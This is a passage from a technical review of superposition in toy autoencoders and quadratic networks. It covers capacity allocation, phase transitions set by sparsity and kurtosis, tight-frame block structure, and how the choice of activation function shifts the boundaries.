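The omitted arrangement is the triangle, W ⊥ (1, 1, 1), in which the three vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. Each pair has an inner product of −1/2, so the output is exact when only one feature is active.

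When two features are active, each pushes the other's output down by half its own value. The formula w²/3 − w³/6, derived above for an overlap of −w, gives an error of 1/12 − 1/48 = 1/16 on each. There are three possible pairs with two errors each, so at v = 1 and small p the triangle costs about

3 × p² × 2/16 = 3p²/8.

This is 12.5% more than the p²/3 of an antipodal pair and a dedicated feature. Including the inputs on which all three features are active gives an exact loss of 3p²/8 + p³/8 for these weights with zero biases, so the triangle does relatively worse as features become denser. Shi and colleagues point out that when all three features have the same value, their vectors cancel and the hidden activations are the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

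Unequal importance does not make the regular triangle optimal either. At small p, its loss is (2 + v)p²/8, which is higher than the lower of the two pairings' losses at every v.

The floor at zero makes the loss from one complete overlap smaller than the loss from three moderate ones. Elhage and colleagues suggest that an equilateral triangle should be optimal for three equally important and equally sparse features. That would be true without the floor, because the error in each collision would then grow with the square of the overlap, as w²/3, giving a loss of 2p²/3 for the pair and p²/2 for the triangle.

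The formula by Chen and colleagues does not distinguish between these two arrangements, because it applies in the limit where no two features are ever active together, and both arrangements have zero loss there. Their losses differ only because features are occasionally active together outside that limit.

Since the triangle is ruled out for sparse features, the boundary at v = 1 can be tested in the same way as the boundary between dropped and superposed. Suppose that v = 1, p is small and the three vectors can turn. Adding up the collision errors, again in a calculation made here, shows that each pairing is a local minimum, because turning the vectors slightly raises the loss. The lowest-loss path from one pairing to another passes close to the regular triangle, so the barrier is about one eighth of the loss, compared with 0.7% at the boundary between dropped and superposed. For sparse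 features, the switch from superposed to dedicated at v = 1 is therefore a true jump, and it should look sharper than the other boundary in a diagram made from well-trained models.

### Bounds for larger models

The number of activity patterns doubles with each added feature, and free weights make the integrals harder. For larger autoencoders, *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) instead proves bounds on how far the loss can fall below that of always outputting zero. Its model has equal importances, no biases and feature values distributed symmetrically around zero, and uses an odd power, such as the cube, in place of the ReLU.

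In the linear case, where overlap does not help, the reduction is at most proportional to pm. With a power activation, the reduction from orthogonal vectors is still only of order pm.

With the cube, overlapping vectors can beat orthogonal ones by a factor of order m². When n is greater than m³ and p is below about 1/m³, the best reduction is of order pm³. In numerical optimisations with 6,000 features and 10 or 15 hidden dimensions, the reduction grew in proportion to p when p was small, consistent with the bounds.

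The proofs do not specify the constants in these bounds. They show that superposition gives a lower loss in this model when features are sparse enough, but not where the boundary lies or whether the best weights change discontinuously there.

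## Capacity allocation as an explanation of jumps and gradual changes

Exact loss calculations locate one boundary at a time. Scherlis and colleagues used the competition between features for hidden dimensions to explain more generally why some changes are abrupt and others gradual. The features' capacities add up to at most m, the number of hidden dimensions, and the best network divides this total among the features in the way that gives the lowest loss.

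### Marginal value

The marginal value of capacity to feature i is −∂L/∂C_i, the amount by which the loss falls per unit of extra capacity. Suppose two features have capacities strictly between 0 and 1, and the marginal value is 3 for one and 2 for the other. Moving 0.01 of a dimension from the second to the first then lowers the loss by about 0.01. An allocation is optimal only if no such move lowers the loss, so all features that share dimensions must have the same marginal value.

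This common value is a threshold for the remaining features. A dropped feature's marginal value is at or below the threshold even at zero capacity, while a dedicated feature's is at or above it even at full capacity.

Equal marginal values do not guarantee a minimum, because the values change as capacity moves between features. If returns diminish, the marginal value of capacity falls for the feature that gains it and rises for the feature that loses it. Any move away from equality then raises the loss, so sharing is stable. If returns increase, the marginal value rises for the feature that gains capacity, and moving more in the same direction keeps lowering the loss until one feature has 0 or the other has 1. At most one feature could then have a fractional capacity, and since the budget m is an integer, every feature ends at 0 or 1.

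As a feature becomes more important, its marginal value rises at every capacity. With diminishing returns, the capacity at which the marginal value meets the threshold moves gradually from 0 to 1, whereas with increasing returns the best capacity jumps from 0 to 1.

The argument assumes that the loss splits into one term per feature, each depending only on that feature's capacity once the vectors have their best lengths. It also assumes that a matrix W exists for every division of the budget and that the best network uses the whole budget. The conclusion is about the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. Scherlis and colleagues have no general definition of capacity for other architectures and losses, and several of them expect large networks to be messier.

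*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that ReLU autoencoders use the whole capacity budget. The researchers trained 3,200 of them with 1,024 equally important features, 16 to 512 hidden dimensions (m) and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. Each network's feature capacities added up to approximately m, with slight deviations when features were very sparse. This total doesn't show how the networks divide the budget, because m dedicated features would use all of it, and so would m antipodal pairs.

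### A quadratic model with an exact solution

Scherlis and colleagues then built a model in which they could prove everything except that training reaches the optimum. The inputs x_i are independent, with mean zero, variance one and the same kurtosis κ, which is the mean of x_i⁴. The network has to compute a single number from them:

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

The model computes Wx, squares each of the m entries, and adds the squares and a bias b to give the output |Wx|² + b.

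In the autoencoder, the relative importance v multiplies a squared error. The coefficient v_i here is instead part of the target, so the loss from ignoring feature i is proportional to v_i². Dropping a feature with v_i = 2 therefore adds four times as much loss as dropping one with v_i = 1.

With the best bias, the expected squared error is

L = (κ − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)².

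The first sum measures how far the network's coefficient on each x_i² is from the correct one. It has the factor κ − 1 because that is the variance of x_i². The second sum comes from products x_i x_j, which are absent from the target but appear in the output whenever two vectors overlap. Scherlis and colleagues call these hallucinated correlations.

This is the same tradeoff between benefit and interference as in the linear autoencoder, except that sparsity now affects the best W. Greater sparsity raises κ, which gives the first sum more weight relative to the second. At κ = 3 the two sums have equal weight. If every v_i is also 1, the loss is twice the linear loss for equally important features, so sharing dimensions can do as well as dropping features, but no better.

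To bring in capacity, let s_i = |W_i|². The definition of capacity gives Σ_j (W_i·W_j)² = s_i²/C_i, where the sum includes j = i, so

L = Σ_i [(κ − 1)(s_i − v_i)² − 2s_i² + 2s_i²/C_i].

The loss now has one term per feature, as the argument requires. For a fixed capacity, setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives the best squared length:

s_i = (κ − 1) v_i C_i / ((κ − 3)C_i + 2)

Substituting this back gives the loss from feature i and the marginal value of capacity to it:

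L_i = (κ − 1) v_i² × 2(1 − C_i) / ((κ − 3)C_i + 2)

−∂L/∂C_i = 2(κ − 1)² v_i² / ((κ − 3)C_i + 2)²

In the marginal value, C_i appears only in the denominator, where it is multiplied by κ − 3. Returns to capacity therefore diminish when κ is above 3, stay constant when it equals 3, and increase when it is below 3. For inputs that are always active and uniformly distributed around zero, κ is 1.8, and giving a feature half a dimension removes only 29% of the loss from dropping that feature. Half a dimension removes 50% at κ = 3 and 89% at κ = 18.

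The marginal value also equals 2(s_i/C_i)². Features that share dimensions therefore all have the same ratio s_i/C_i, called λ below. Setting the ratio to λ and solving for the capacity gives

C_i = ((κ − 1)v_i/λ − 2) / (κ − 3) for κ > 3,

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. The value of λ follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to m.

This explanation requires a matrix W with these capacities and lengths. If WWᵀ equals λ times the identity matrix, then Σ_j (W_i·W_j)² = λs_i, so each capacity is s_i/λ. Scherlis and colleagues prove that such a matrix exists for any capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to the number of dimensions. The shared features can have this arrangement within one subspace, and each dedicated feature gets its own dimension orthogonal to that subspace.

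All three outcomes can occur in a single network. Take six features with coefficients 4, 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, three dimensions and κ = 18. The formula gives λ = 17/12 and these capacities:

| Coefficient v_i | Capacity C_i | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Dedicated |
| 2 | 1 | Dedicated |
| 1 | 2/3 | Superposed |
| 1/2 | 4/15 | Superposed |
| 1/4 | 1/15 | Superposed |
| 1/8 | 0 | Dropped |

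The last three features together get a third of a dimension. The loss is 2.91, compared with 5.58 if the first three features have dedicated dimensions and the network drops the others. At κ = 3 or below, that all-or-nothing arrangement would be best.

### Why the threshold is a kurtosis of 3

Rearranging the loss shows what is special about the number 3. Let e_ii = |W_i|² − v_i be the error in the coefficient of x_i², and let e_ij = W_i·W_j for two different features. Then

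L = 2 Σ_{i,j} e_ij² + (κ − 3) Σ_i e_ii².

Suppose every v_i is 1. The first sum then has the same minimum for every m-dimensional subspace, whether or not it lines up with individual features. Only the second sum depends on how the errors are divided among the features. When κ is above 3, the second sum penalises squared errors, which favours many moderate errors over a few large ones, so the features share dimensions. When κ is below 3, the sum is negative and favours putting all the error on a few features, so the network drops those and represents the others perfectly.

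A Gaussian distribution also has a kurtosis of 3. Independent Gaussian inputs with equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so the data contain no information about which directions are the features. The quadratic loss depends on the inputs only through their moments up to the fourth. Any other independent inputs with kurtosis 3 therefore give the same loss as Gaussian ones, even though their distribution does identify the feature directions.

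The same threshold appears in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (2019), which concerns quadratic networks trained to match another quadratic network. At a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero, the weights satisfy an equation in which some terms single out individual input coordinates. Those terms are multiplied by μ_4 − 3μ_2², where μ_2 and μ_4 are the second and fourth moments of an input, so they vanish at kurtosis 3.

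Sparsity matters in this model only because it raises kurtosis. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values have mean zero and kurtosis κ_z, then its overall kurtosis is κ_z/p. Sharing becomes worthwhile when this exceeds 3. For values distributed uniformly around zero, κ_z is 9/5, so the threshold is p = 0.6. For values of +1 or −1 with equal probability, κ_z is 1 and the threshold is p = 1/3. Gaussian values have κ_z = 3, so any sparsity is enough. Distributions with heavier tails than the Gaussian have κ_z above 3, so they favour sharing even among features that are never zero.

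The kurtosis threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic model's loss. Shi and colleagues caution that anyone applying it to another model must first specify which moment matters, whether the features have mean zero and what the objective is. For example, in a ReLU autoencoder with two features in one dimension, comparing the fixed candidates gave a triple point at p = 4/7 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the kurtosis after subtracting the mean is about 2.05. For 0-or-1 features, the corresponding threshold was p = 1/3, where the kurtosis is 1.5. Sharing thus becomes worthwhile at a lower kurtosis than in the quadratic model, and at a different kurtosis for each distribution.

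### Six features in three dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues drew the phase diagram by varying the coefficient of one feature, v, while the others all had coefficient 1. If all n features share dimensions, the requirement that capacities add up to m gives

λ = (κ − 1)(n − 1 + v) / ((κ − 3)m + 2n).

Setting the varied feature's capacity to 0 and to 1 then gives the two boundaries for κ > 3. The feature is dropped when

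v ≤ 2(n − 1) / ((κ − 3)m + 2(n − 1))

and dedicated when

v ≥ (κ − 1)(n − 1) / ((κ − 3)(m − 1) + 2(n − 1)).

Between these values it shares dimensions. For six features in three dimensions, with inputs spread evenly around zero when active, the boundaries are as follows:

| p | κ | Dropped below | Dedicated above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
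| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

At p = 0.6, the feature jumps from dropped to dedicated as v passes 1. The same jump occurs at every higher p, because capacity has increasing returns there and the three features with the largest coefficients receive all of it.

At p = 0.1, the change is spread over a more than tenfold increase in v. The varied feature's capacity is zero up to v ≈ 0.18, then rises to 0.21 at v = 0.5, 0.50 at v = 1 and 0.95 at v = 2, and reaches 1 at v ≈ 2.1. Over the same range, the capacity of each of the other five features falls from 3/5 to 2/5. The loss from dropping the varied feature grows with v², so over this range it rises from about 0.03 to 4.5 times the loss from dropping one of the others.

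As features become sparser, the lower boundary approaches zero, but the upper one approaches (n − 1)/(m − 1), which is 2.5 here. At very high kurtosis, the capacities of shared features are almost proportional to their coefficients. When the varied feature has a whole dimension, the other five share two dimensions, or 2/5 each, so its coefficient must be 5/2 times theirs. With five dimensions instead of three, the upper boundary approaches only 1.25.

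The diagram therefore has a line of jumps at v = 1 for all κ below 3. The line ends at κ = 3, at what Scherlis and colleagues call the critical point. Beyond it, a wedge-shaped region of sharing opens between dropped and dedicated. At the critical point, the marginal value is constant and equal for all six features, so every division of capacity that uses all three dimensions gives the same loss, whether the varied feature is dropped, dedicated or superposed. Trained networks should vary most near this point, since the alternatives have nearly the same loss.

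By Ziyin and Ueda's definitions, the jumps are first-order transitions and the edges of the wedge are second-order. At κ = 2, for example, the slope of the lowest loss with respect to v drops from 2 to 0 as v passes 1. At κ = 18, the slope is continuous, but its rate of change switches from 34 to about −3.2 where the feature starts to share, and from about −3.2 to 0 where it becomes dedicated. These transitions come from features competing for limited capacity, whereas those in Ziyin and Ueda's networks depended on a penalty on large weights.

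A diagram of the varied feature does not show a jump that occurs among the other five features. Their coefficients are exactly equal, so they are at a critical point among themselves at κ = 3, whatever the value of v. If v is below 1, the network gives three of them dedicated dimensions and drops the other two just below κ = 3, but gives each of the five a capacity of 3/5 just above it. If their coefficients differed slightly, this jump would become a rapid but continuous change.

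### Trained models and the comparison with physics

Scherlis and colleagues trained quadratic networks at points across the diagram, and the results agreed well qualitatively with the calculation. At low kurtosis, the varied feature's capacity jumped from 0 to 1. At higher kurtosis, a region of sharing appeared in which its capacity rose steadily, without the plateau near 1/2 that they found in ReLU autoencoders. Diagrams for three and five hidden dimensions looked similar, and changing the activation function preserved the general shape.

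They noticed a resemblance to physical systems, such as a liquid and its vapour, in which a line of abrupt transitions ends at a critical point. Below about 32 °C, enough pressure makes ethane vapour condense abruptly into liquid. Above that temperature, compression makes ethane denser gradually, with no boundary between liquid and vapour.

To make the comparison more precise, they suggest using the marginal value as the order parameter, the quantity physicists track to distinguish one phase from another. Along the line of jumps, the varied feature's marginal value is 2 on the dedicated side and (κ − 1)²/2 on the dropped side. The difference is largest for dense features, shrinks as κ rises, and reaches zero at κ = 3. Everywhere else in the diagram, the marginal value is continuous.

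Scherlis and colleagues also point out differences from physical phase transitions. Around an ordinary critical point, a physical order parameter changes smoothly once the jump has disappeared. In the quadratic model, the rate of change of the marginal value is discontinuous at both edges of the region of sharing, so two boundaries continue beyond the critical point. This looks more like a tricritical point, where a line of abrupt transitions meets a line of continuous ones, except that here there are two continuous lines. It is also unclear whether the model has anything corresponding to critical exponents, the numbers that describe how physical quantities behave close to a critical point and that very different materials can share.

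### Why the sparse ReLU model jumps

For dense features, the two models agree fairly well. In both, a feature goes almost directly from dropped to dedicated near v = 1, apart from a thin strip where the ReLU makes sharing possible. For sparse features, the representation changes gradually in the quadratic model but jumps in the ReLU autoencoder when it enters and leaves the superposed region.

Part of the explanation is that the ReLU loss depends on more than capacities and lengths. For example, three equally weighted features in two dimensions can form a triangle, with a capacity of 2/3 each, or an antipodal pair and a dedicated feature, with capacities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Both arrangements use the whole capacity budget of 2. In the quadratic model at κ = 18, with the best lengths for each arrangement, the triangle has a loss of 2.83 and the pair arrangement 3.58. In the sparse ReLU autoencoder,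 the triangle's loss is 12.5% higher than the pair arrangement's.

Jermyn (2022), a co-author of the capacity paper, explains in *Toy Models and Tegum Products* why the form of the loss can matter in this way. He considers a loss that grows as some power of the overlap between two vectors. With a high power, the largest overlaps dominate, so it is best to keep every overlap mild by spreading all the vectors over one large space. With a low power, the number of overlapping pairs matters more, so it is better to split the space into many small orthogonal subspaces, each with a few strongly overlapping vectors. His first formula for the best number of subspaces was wrong. The numerical calculation that replaced it used 100,000 features and 10,000 dimensions, and one large space became the best choice at a power slightly above 2.

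In the quadratic model, the loss from interference grows as exactly the square of the overlap between features. In the ReLU autoencoder, a negative overlap of size w between two features adds w²/3 − w³/6 to the loss when both are active. This added loss grows roughly as the square of w while w is small, but only in proportion to w as w approaches 1. By Jermyn's reasoning, the ReLU should favour a few strong overlaps over many mild ones, at least while there are few enough features to fit them all into antipodal pairs.

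That preference removes the intermediate arrangements that a gradual change would pass through. In the quadratic model with three features and two dimensions, raising v at κ = 18 gradually turns all three vectors. The varied feature's capacity starts to rise at v ≈ 0.12, passes 2/3 at v = 1 and reaches 1 at v ≈ 1.8. In the sparse ReLU model, however, the arrangements between two pairings have a higher loss than either pairing, so the varied feature's capacity jumps from 1/2 to 1 at v = 1.

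The ReLU model's boundary between dropped and superposed features fits the marginal-value argument more directly. When two sparse features share one dimension, the ReLU's floor at zero limits how much the extra feature can harm the first, so the returns from giving the extra feature more capacity initially increase. They diminish once the network reconstructs most of that feature.

At the boundary calculated earlier, returns increase until the extra feature's capacity reaches about 0.17 and diminish after that. A feature with this pattern of returns never settles at a very small capacity, so its capacity jumps straight to about 0.26, past the region of increasing returns.

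The models also give different results for very important features. In the quadratic model with six features and three dimensions, a feature with a coefficient more than 2.5 times that of the others has a dedicated dimension at any sparsity. In trained ReLU autoencoders of the same size, even a vastly more important feature sometimes stayed superposed. An antipodal partner adds very little to a sparse feature's loss in the autoencoders, whereas any overlap in the quadratic model adds a fixed amount however rare the features are.

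## Transitions between arrangements of features that share dimensions

The phase diagrams so far treat superposition as a single outcome. With more features and dimensions, there are many ways for features to share dimensions, and the best one for a network can change abruptly. Elhage and colleagues compare this to ice, which has several crystal forms even though we usually think of it as one phase of water.

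### Plateaus among identical features

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. All features in a network had the same importance and sparsity, and only the sparsity varied between networks. They counted the represented features by adding up the squared lengths |W_i|². Dividing 30 by this sum gives the number of dimensions per represented feature.

The ratio of hidden dimensions to represented features stayed near 1 for dense features and near 1/2 over a wide range of higher sparsities. It would have fallen steadily if the networks had packed features a little more tightly with each increase in sparsity. At 1/2, the networks stored about 60 features as antipodal pairs. As long as there were many more input features than hidden dimensions, doubling the hidden dimensions doubled the number of represented features, so network size had little effect on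 the ratio.

The plateau at 1 can occur whether or not features have dedicated directions. When features are very dense, the model behaves almost linearly, and a linear network with equally important features has the same loss whichever 30-dimensional subspace it projects its input onto. The squared lengths then add up to 30 whether the network dedicates a direction to each of 30 features or spreads all 400 over the 30 dimensions, with an average capacity of 0.075. Elhage and colleagues say this freedom is why they saw no cluster of features with a capacity of 1.

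The individual capacities did cluster at other values:

| Capacity | Arrangement | Features | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (like a cube with one face turned by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 |
| 0 | Dropped | | |

Each nonzero fraction is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. If k vectors of length 1 spread evenly over d dimensions, their squared components along any one direction add up to k/d. This sum is the denominator of the capacity formula, so each feature has capacity d/k.

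The signs of the overlaps help explain why 1/2 is a prominent value, since the ReLU removes negative interference more easily than positive interference. A standard result in geometry is that at most 2d vectors in d dimensions can avoid positive overlaps with one another, and only d orthogonal antipodal pairs reach that limit. A network that represents more than two features per dimension must therefore have some positive overlaps. Pentagons and square antiprisms have them, while pairs, triangles and tetrahedra do not.

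It is less clear why triangles and tetrahedra appear at all. Assuming unit vectors, zero biases and a network that always has more features to store, the loss formulas derived earlier give antipodal pairs a lower loss than triangles for p below about 0.74. Dedicated features have a lower loss than triangles for p above about 0.49, so triangles are never the best of the three. Other lengths and biases might make them optimal over some range of sparsity, or the training runs might have ended in local minima.

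### Orthogonal blocks

Elhage and colleagues noticed that many of the arrangements resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. Five charges form a triangular bipyramid, with three around the equator and one at each pole. The triangle lies in a plane orthogonal to the line between the poles, so when five features are arranged this way, the three on the equator each have capacity 2/3 and the two at the poles each have 1/2. The trained networks had no cluster at 3/5, the capacity each feature would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally.

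Scherlis and colleagues prove that this kind of splitting occurs whenever the capacities add up to m. The feature vectors fall into blocks that are orthogonal to one another, so features in different blocks do not interfere. Within each block, the vectors spread evenly over its dimensions, meaning that WWᵀ restricted to the block equals a number λ times the identity matrix. Mathematicians call such a set of vectors a tight frame. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the triangle, for which λ is 3/2, as an example in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*.

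As before, each feature's capacity is |W_i|²/λ, so the capacities in a block add up to the block's number of dimensions. A dedicated feature is a block of its own. The capacities of two features in a one-dimensional block add up to 1, so one can gain capacity only if the other loses the same amount.

Capacity can still change gradually within a block. If one vector grows relative to the others, its capacity rises and it turns away from them, until at capacity 1 it separates into its own block. If the vector shrinks to zero, the network drops the feature. Features change this way in the quadratic model, where all the superposed features form one large block.

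The ReLU autoencoder is different because it reconstructs a sparse feature accurately only if the feature's vector has a length close to 1. If all the vectors in a block have the same length, each feature has capacity d/k, which can change only if the features regroup. This explains the large regions where capacity is near 1/2 in the autoencoder diagrams by Scherlis and colleagues. As one member of an antipodal pair becomes more important, both vectors can keep a length near 1, so both capacities stay near 1/2 until the pair breaks up.

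Scherlis and colleagues suggest why the autoencoder tends to form small blocks. In one large block, the capacities fix every length up to a common factor, which may conflict with the lengths that reconstruction requires. A network with many small blocks can scale each one separately. However, the capacities in each block must add up to an integer, which rules out most ways of dividing the total capacity.

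A feature can have capacity 1/2 without being part of an antipodal pair. For example, sixty vectors of equal length spread evenly over 30 dimensions each have capacity 1/2, even if no two point in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues identified the pairs by inspecting the overlaps between features.

### Recovering the blocks from the weights

Ivanov and colleagues developed a way to find these groups without knowing in advance which features belong together. They analyse the eigenvalues and eigenspaces of F = WWᵀ, an m-by-m matrix that does not depend on the order of the features. An eigenspace is a set of directions that F stretches by the same factor, the eigenvalue. In their example, three features named rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and two features named heads and tails form an antipodal pair along the remaining axis. F has eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane and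 2 along the axis. Since all five vectors have length 1, their capacities are the reciprocals of these eigenvalues, 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each in the pair.

Their main theorem states that if the capacities add up to m, every feature vector lies in a single eigenspace of F. The proof compares two averages:

- A feature's capacity is its squared length divided by the average eigenvalue along its vector, where each eigenspace counts according to the share of the vector's squared length in it.
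- Its capacity cannot exceed its squared length multiplied by the average of the reciprocal eigenvalues, because the product of the two averages is at least 1.
- These upper limits add up to exactly m. If the capacities do too, every feature must reach its limit, which is possible only if its vector involves a single eigenvalue.

Features with the same eigenvalue then form a tight frame, which agrees with the block structure that Scherlis and colleagues derived. A plot of capacity against squared length should show one straight line for each eigenvalue λ, with slope 1/λ.

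Ivanov and colleagues checked this prediction on about 3.3 million features from their 3,200 trained networks. The lines fitted best at low sparsity, where interference is strong. At high sparsity, where the capacities fell slightly short of m, some features spread over several eigenspaces, so the block account is only approximate for the rarest features. The researchers verified only in toy models that networks use their full capacity. The theorem also restricts which arrangements are possible without determining which has the lowest loss.

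Eigenvalues also cannot separate blocks that share the same λ. Thirty antipodal pairs of unit vectors all have eigenvalue 2, so they appear as one group that fills the whole space. To identify a group's shape, Ivanov and colleagues use its matrix of overlaps, WᵀW. A group of d + 1 features in d dimensions is a simplex (a pair, triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional equivalent) exactly when WᵀW maps only the direction in which all features are equally active to zero and stretches every direction orthogonal to it by the same factor. This test distinguishes an antipodal pair from two identical vectors, which have the same capacities, because WᵀW maps (1, 1) to zero for the antipodal pair and (1, −1) to zero for the identical vectors.

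These regular shapes may be specific to small problems. *Emergent phases of superposition* associates them with networks with few hidden dimensions and few features active at once.

### From a pentagon to two pairs

Identical features can form regular shapes, but features in real data differ in frequency and importance. Elhage and colleagues tested how a regular shape changes when one feature differs from the rest. They trained networks with five equally important features and two hidden dimensions, keeping the activation probability of four features at p = 0.05 and varying that of the fifth.

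When all five features were equally frequent, the best solution was a regular pentagon. The other vectors moved smoothly away from the fifth feature as it became more frequent, and closer to it as it became rarer. Once the fifth feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two antipodal pairs, with the fifth feature dropped.

Training had difficulty moving between the two shapes, so many runs ended in the worse one. Elhage and colleagues plotted the losses of these runs along with the best ones. The losses lay on two curves, one for pentagons and one for pairs, and each curve continued past the point where they crossed. The best shape changed at this crossing, which identifies the switch as first-order. Plotting only the best run at each probability would have shown at most a slight kink there.

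This evidence is more direct than a sharp boundary in a phase diagram because both solutions are visible on both sides of the transition. It also comes from trained weights that were free to deform, whereas the calculated diagrams use fixed choices of W.

The loss formula by Chen and colleagues, which assumes that exactly one feature is active on each input, helps explain where the switch occurs. Their best regular pentagon has vectors of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28. Neighbouring vectors overlap positively, but with this bias a neighbour causes an error only when its value exceeds about 0.67. The drawback is that the network also outputs zero for a feature whose own value is below about 0.21.

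For inputs with one active feature, this pentagon has an average loss of 0.0158. The two pairs have an average loss of zero if the active feature is one of the four they represent and 1/3 if it is the dropped one. If features never occurred together, the regular pentagon would therefore have the lower loss until the fifth feature was about five times rarer than the others. Deforming the pentagon would extend this range.

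At p = 0.05, exactly one of five equally frequent features is active on about 20% of inputs, and two or more are active on about 2%. Simultaneous activation causes more interference in the pentagon, because each vector overlaps with all the others, while a feature in an antipodal pair overlaps only with its partner. This favours the pairs and helps explain why the switch occurs at a factor of about 2.5.

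### The amount of data and the favoured polygon

So far, the best arrangement has meant the one with the lowest expected loss, which assumes unlimited data. Chen and colleagues studied which arrangement is favoured when the number of training examples, N, is limited. They used Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and biases, based on how well that setting fits the examples and on a prior distribution chosen beforehand.

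A region of weight space can have a high total probability because its best solution fits well, or because it contains many solutions that fit almost as well. Chen and colleagues compare regions by their free energy, which is approximately

NL + λ log N + c.

Here L is the expected loss of the region's best solution, and c is a constant estimated from the prior. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity and is unrelated to the λ of a tight frame. In simple cases, it is half the number of independent directions in which changing the weights and biases raises the loss. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Since NL grows faster than λ log N, a simple arrangement can be the most probable when there are few examples, and a more complex one with a lower loss replaces it as N increases.

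With six features in two dimensions, the main competitors are a pentagon that drops one feature and a hexagon that represents all six:

| Arrangement | Loss L | Complexity λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, one feature dropped | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The pentagon is simpler because the two components of the dropped feature's vector and its bias can vary without affecting the loss, as long as the bias is negative enough. The hexagon fixes these three numbers, which adds 3/2 to λ.

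The two free energies are equal at N ≈ 601. The formula gives odds of about six to one for the pentagon at 500 examples and six to one for the hexagon at 700. The prior affects this prediction considerably, since it favours small weights and the hexagon's weights are larger. Without the difference in c, the switch would come at about 445 examples.

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction by drawing samples from the Bayesian distribution for ten datasets at each dataset size N. They classified each sample by the number of corners in the polygon around its feature vectors and the number of positive biases. The most common arrangement changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the predicted value. The classification became unreliable below about 400 examples, and they advise against reading much into the agreement with the prediction in that range.

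With five features, the same trade-off produced a switch from two antipodal pairs to a pentagon. Having too few examples can therefore favour the pairs even when all five features are equally frequent and the pentagon has the lower loss.

The hexagon result depends on features never being active together. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features in two dimensions do not form a hexagon in networks trained on data where features occur together. More data favours the arrangement with the lower expected loss, but which arrangement that is still depends on how often features are active together.

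## Experiments that change the activation function, architecture or data

Most of the boundaries described so far are for a network that uses the same matrix to compress and expand its input, applies a ReLU to its outputs, and minimises squared error on independent, equally rare features. Several researchers have changed one or more of these assumptions. Few drew a full phase diagram, but the loss formulas for two features often show which way a boundary should move.

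### The activation function and the task

Sachan saw the phase diagrams change with other activation functions and took this as a sign that some functions lead to more superposition than others. Scherlis and colleagues combined three activation functions with two tasks, always using six features, one of which varied in importance. The functions were the square, the ReLU and the GELU, a smooth curve that resembles the ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs.

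One task was to reconstruct the features, as in the original autoencoder. The other was to compute a single number, Σ_i v_i φ(x_i), where φ is the activation function. φ acts on the outputs in the reconstruction task and on the hidden layer in the computation task. Changing φ changes the target only in the computation task.

In the computation task, all three functions gave diagrams of the same general shape, with a jump from dropped to dedicated at low sparsity and a gradual change at high sparsity. The jump therefore does not depend on using the square function, the only one of the three for which Scherlis and colleagues have an exact solution.

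The reconstruction task gave a wider superposed region, which contains the capacity plateau near 1/2 described earlier. Six features sharing three dimensions equally would each get 1/2, so this value is unsurprising when all six are equally important. But it is unusual that capacity stays near 1/2 as importance changes.

The boundary between superposed and dedicated representations was the least robust. Features that were far more important than the others sometimes stayed superposed in the autoencoders with three dimensions, but not in those with five dimensions or in the computation task.

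The activation function matters more in an autoencoder because it is applied to the output, where interference appears. A ReLU turns negative interference into zero, which is the correct value, but a GELU only shrinks it toward zero. For example, if two features form an antipodal pair with squared lengths of 1.2 and zero biases, and one of them is active with value 0.8, the GELU network outputs 0.80 for the active feature and −0.16 for the inactive one. With a GELU, sharing a dimension therefore causes errors even when only one feature is active.

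This moves the boundary for very rare features. In a ReLU network, sharing beats dropping at any importance once features are rare enough. With the GELU weights above, the extra feature adds a mean squared error of about 0.02 to the other output whenever it is active alone, while dropping it gives an error of 1/3. Sharing is then better than dropping only if the extra feature's relative importance v is above about 0.06, however rare the features are. Biases can't remove the 0.02 error because the network must output almost exactly zero for the many empty inputs.

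Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, compared ReLU with five other activation functions. A later blog post, *minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition*, confirmed their findings and added 20 more functions. GELU and the similar SiLU reduced superposition, sigmoid extended it to many more neurons, and tanh eliminated it.

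The shapes of these functions may explain this. Tanh lets most negative interference through (tanh(−0.8) is −0.66), so the network behaves much like a linear one. A sigmoid with a strongly negative bias stays close to zero for negative interference and for small positive interference, so it can tolerate more overlap than a ReLU.

The blog post also reports large differences in superposition between similar functions, such as CELU and GELU, without corresponding differences in loss. More superposition lowered the loss by at most a factor of ten. These results show how much superposition occurs, but not where the boundaries in a phase diagram are.

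### Hidden neurons and untied weights

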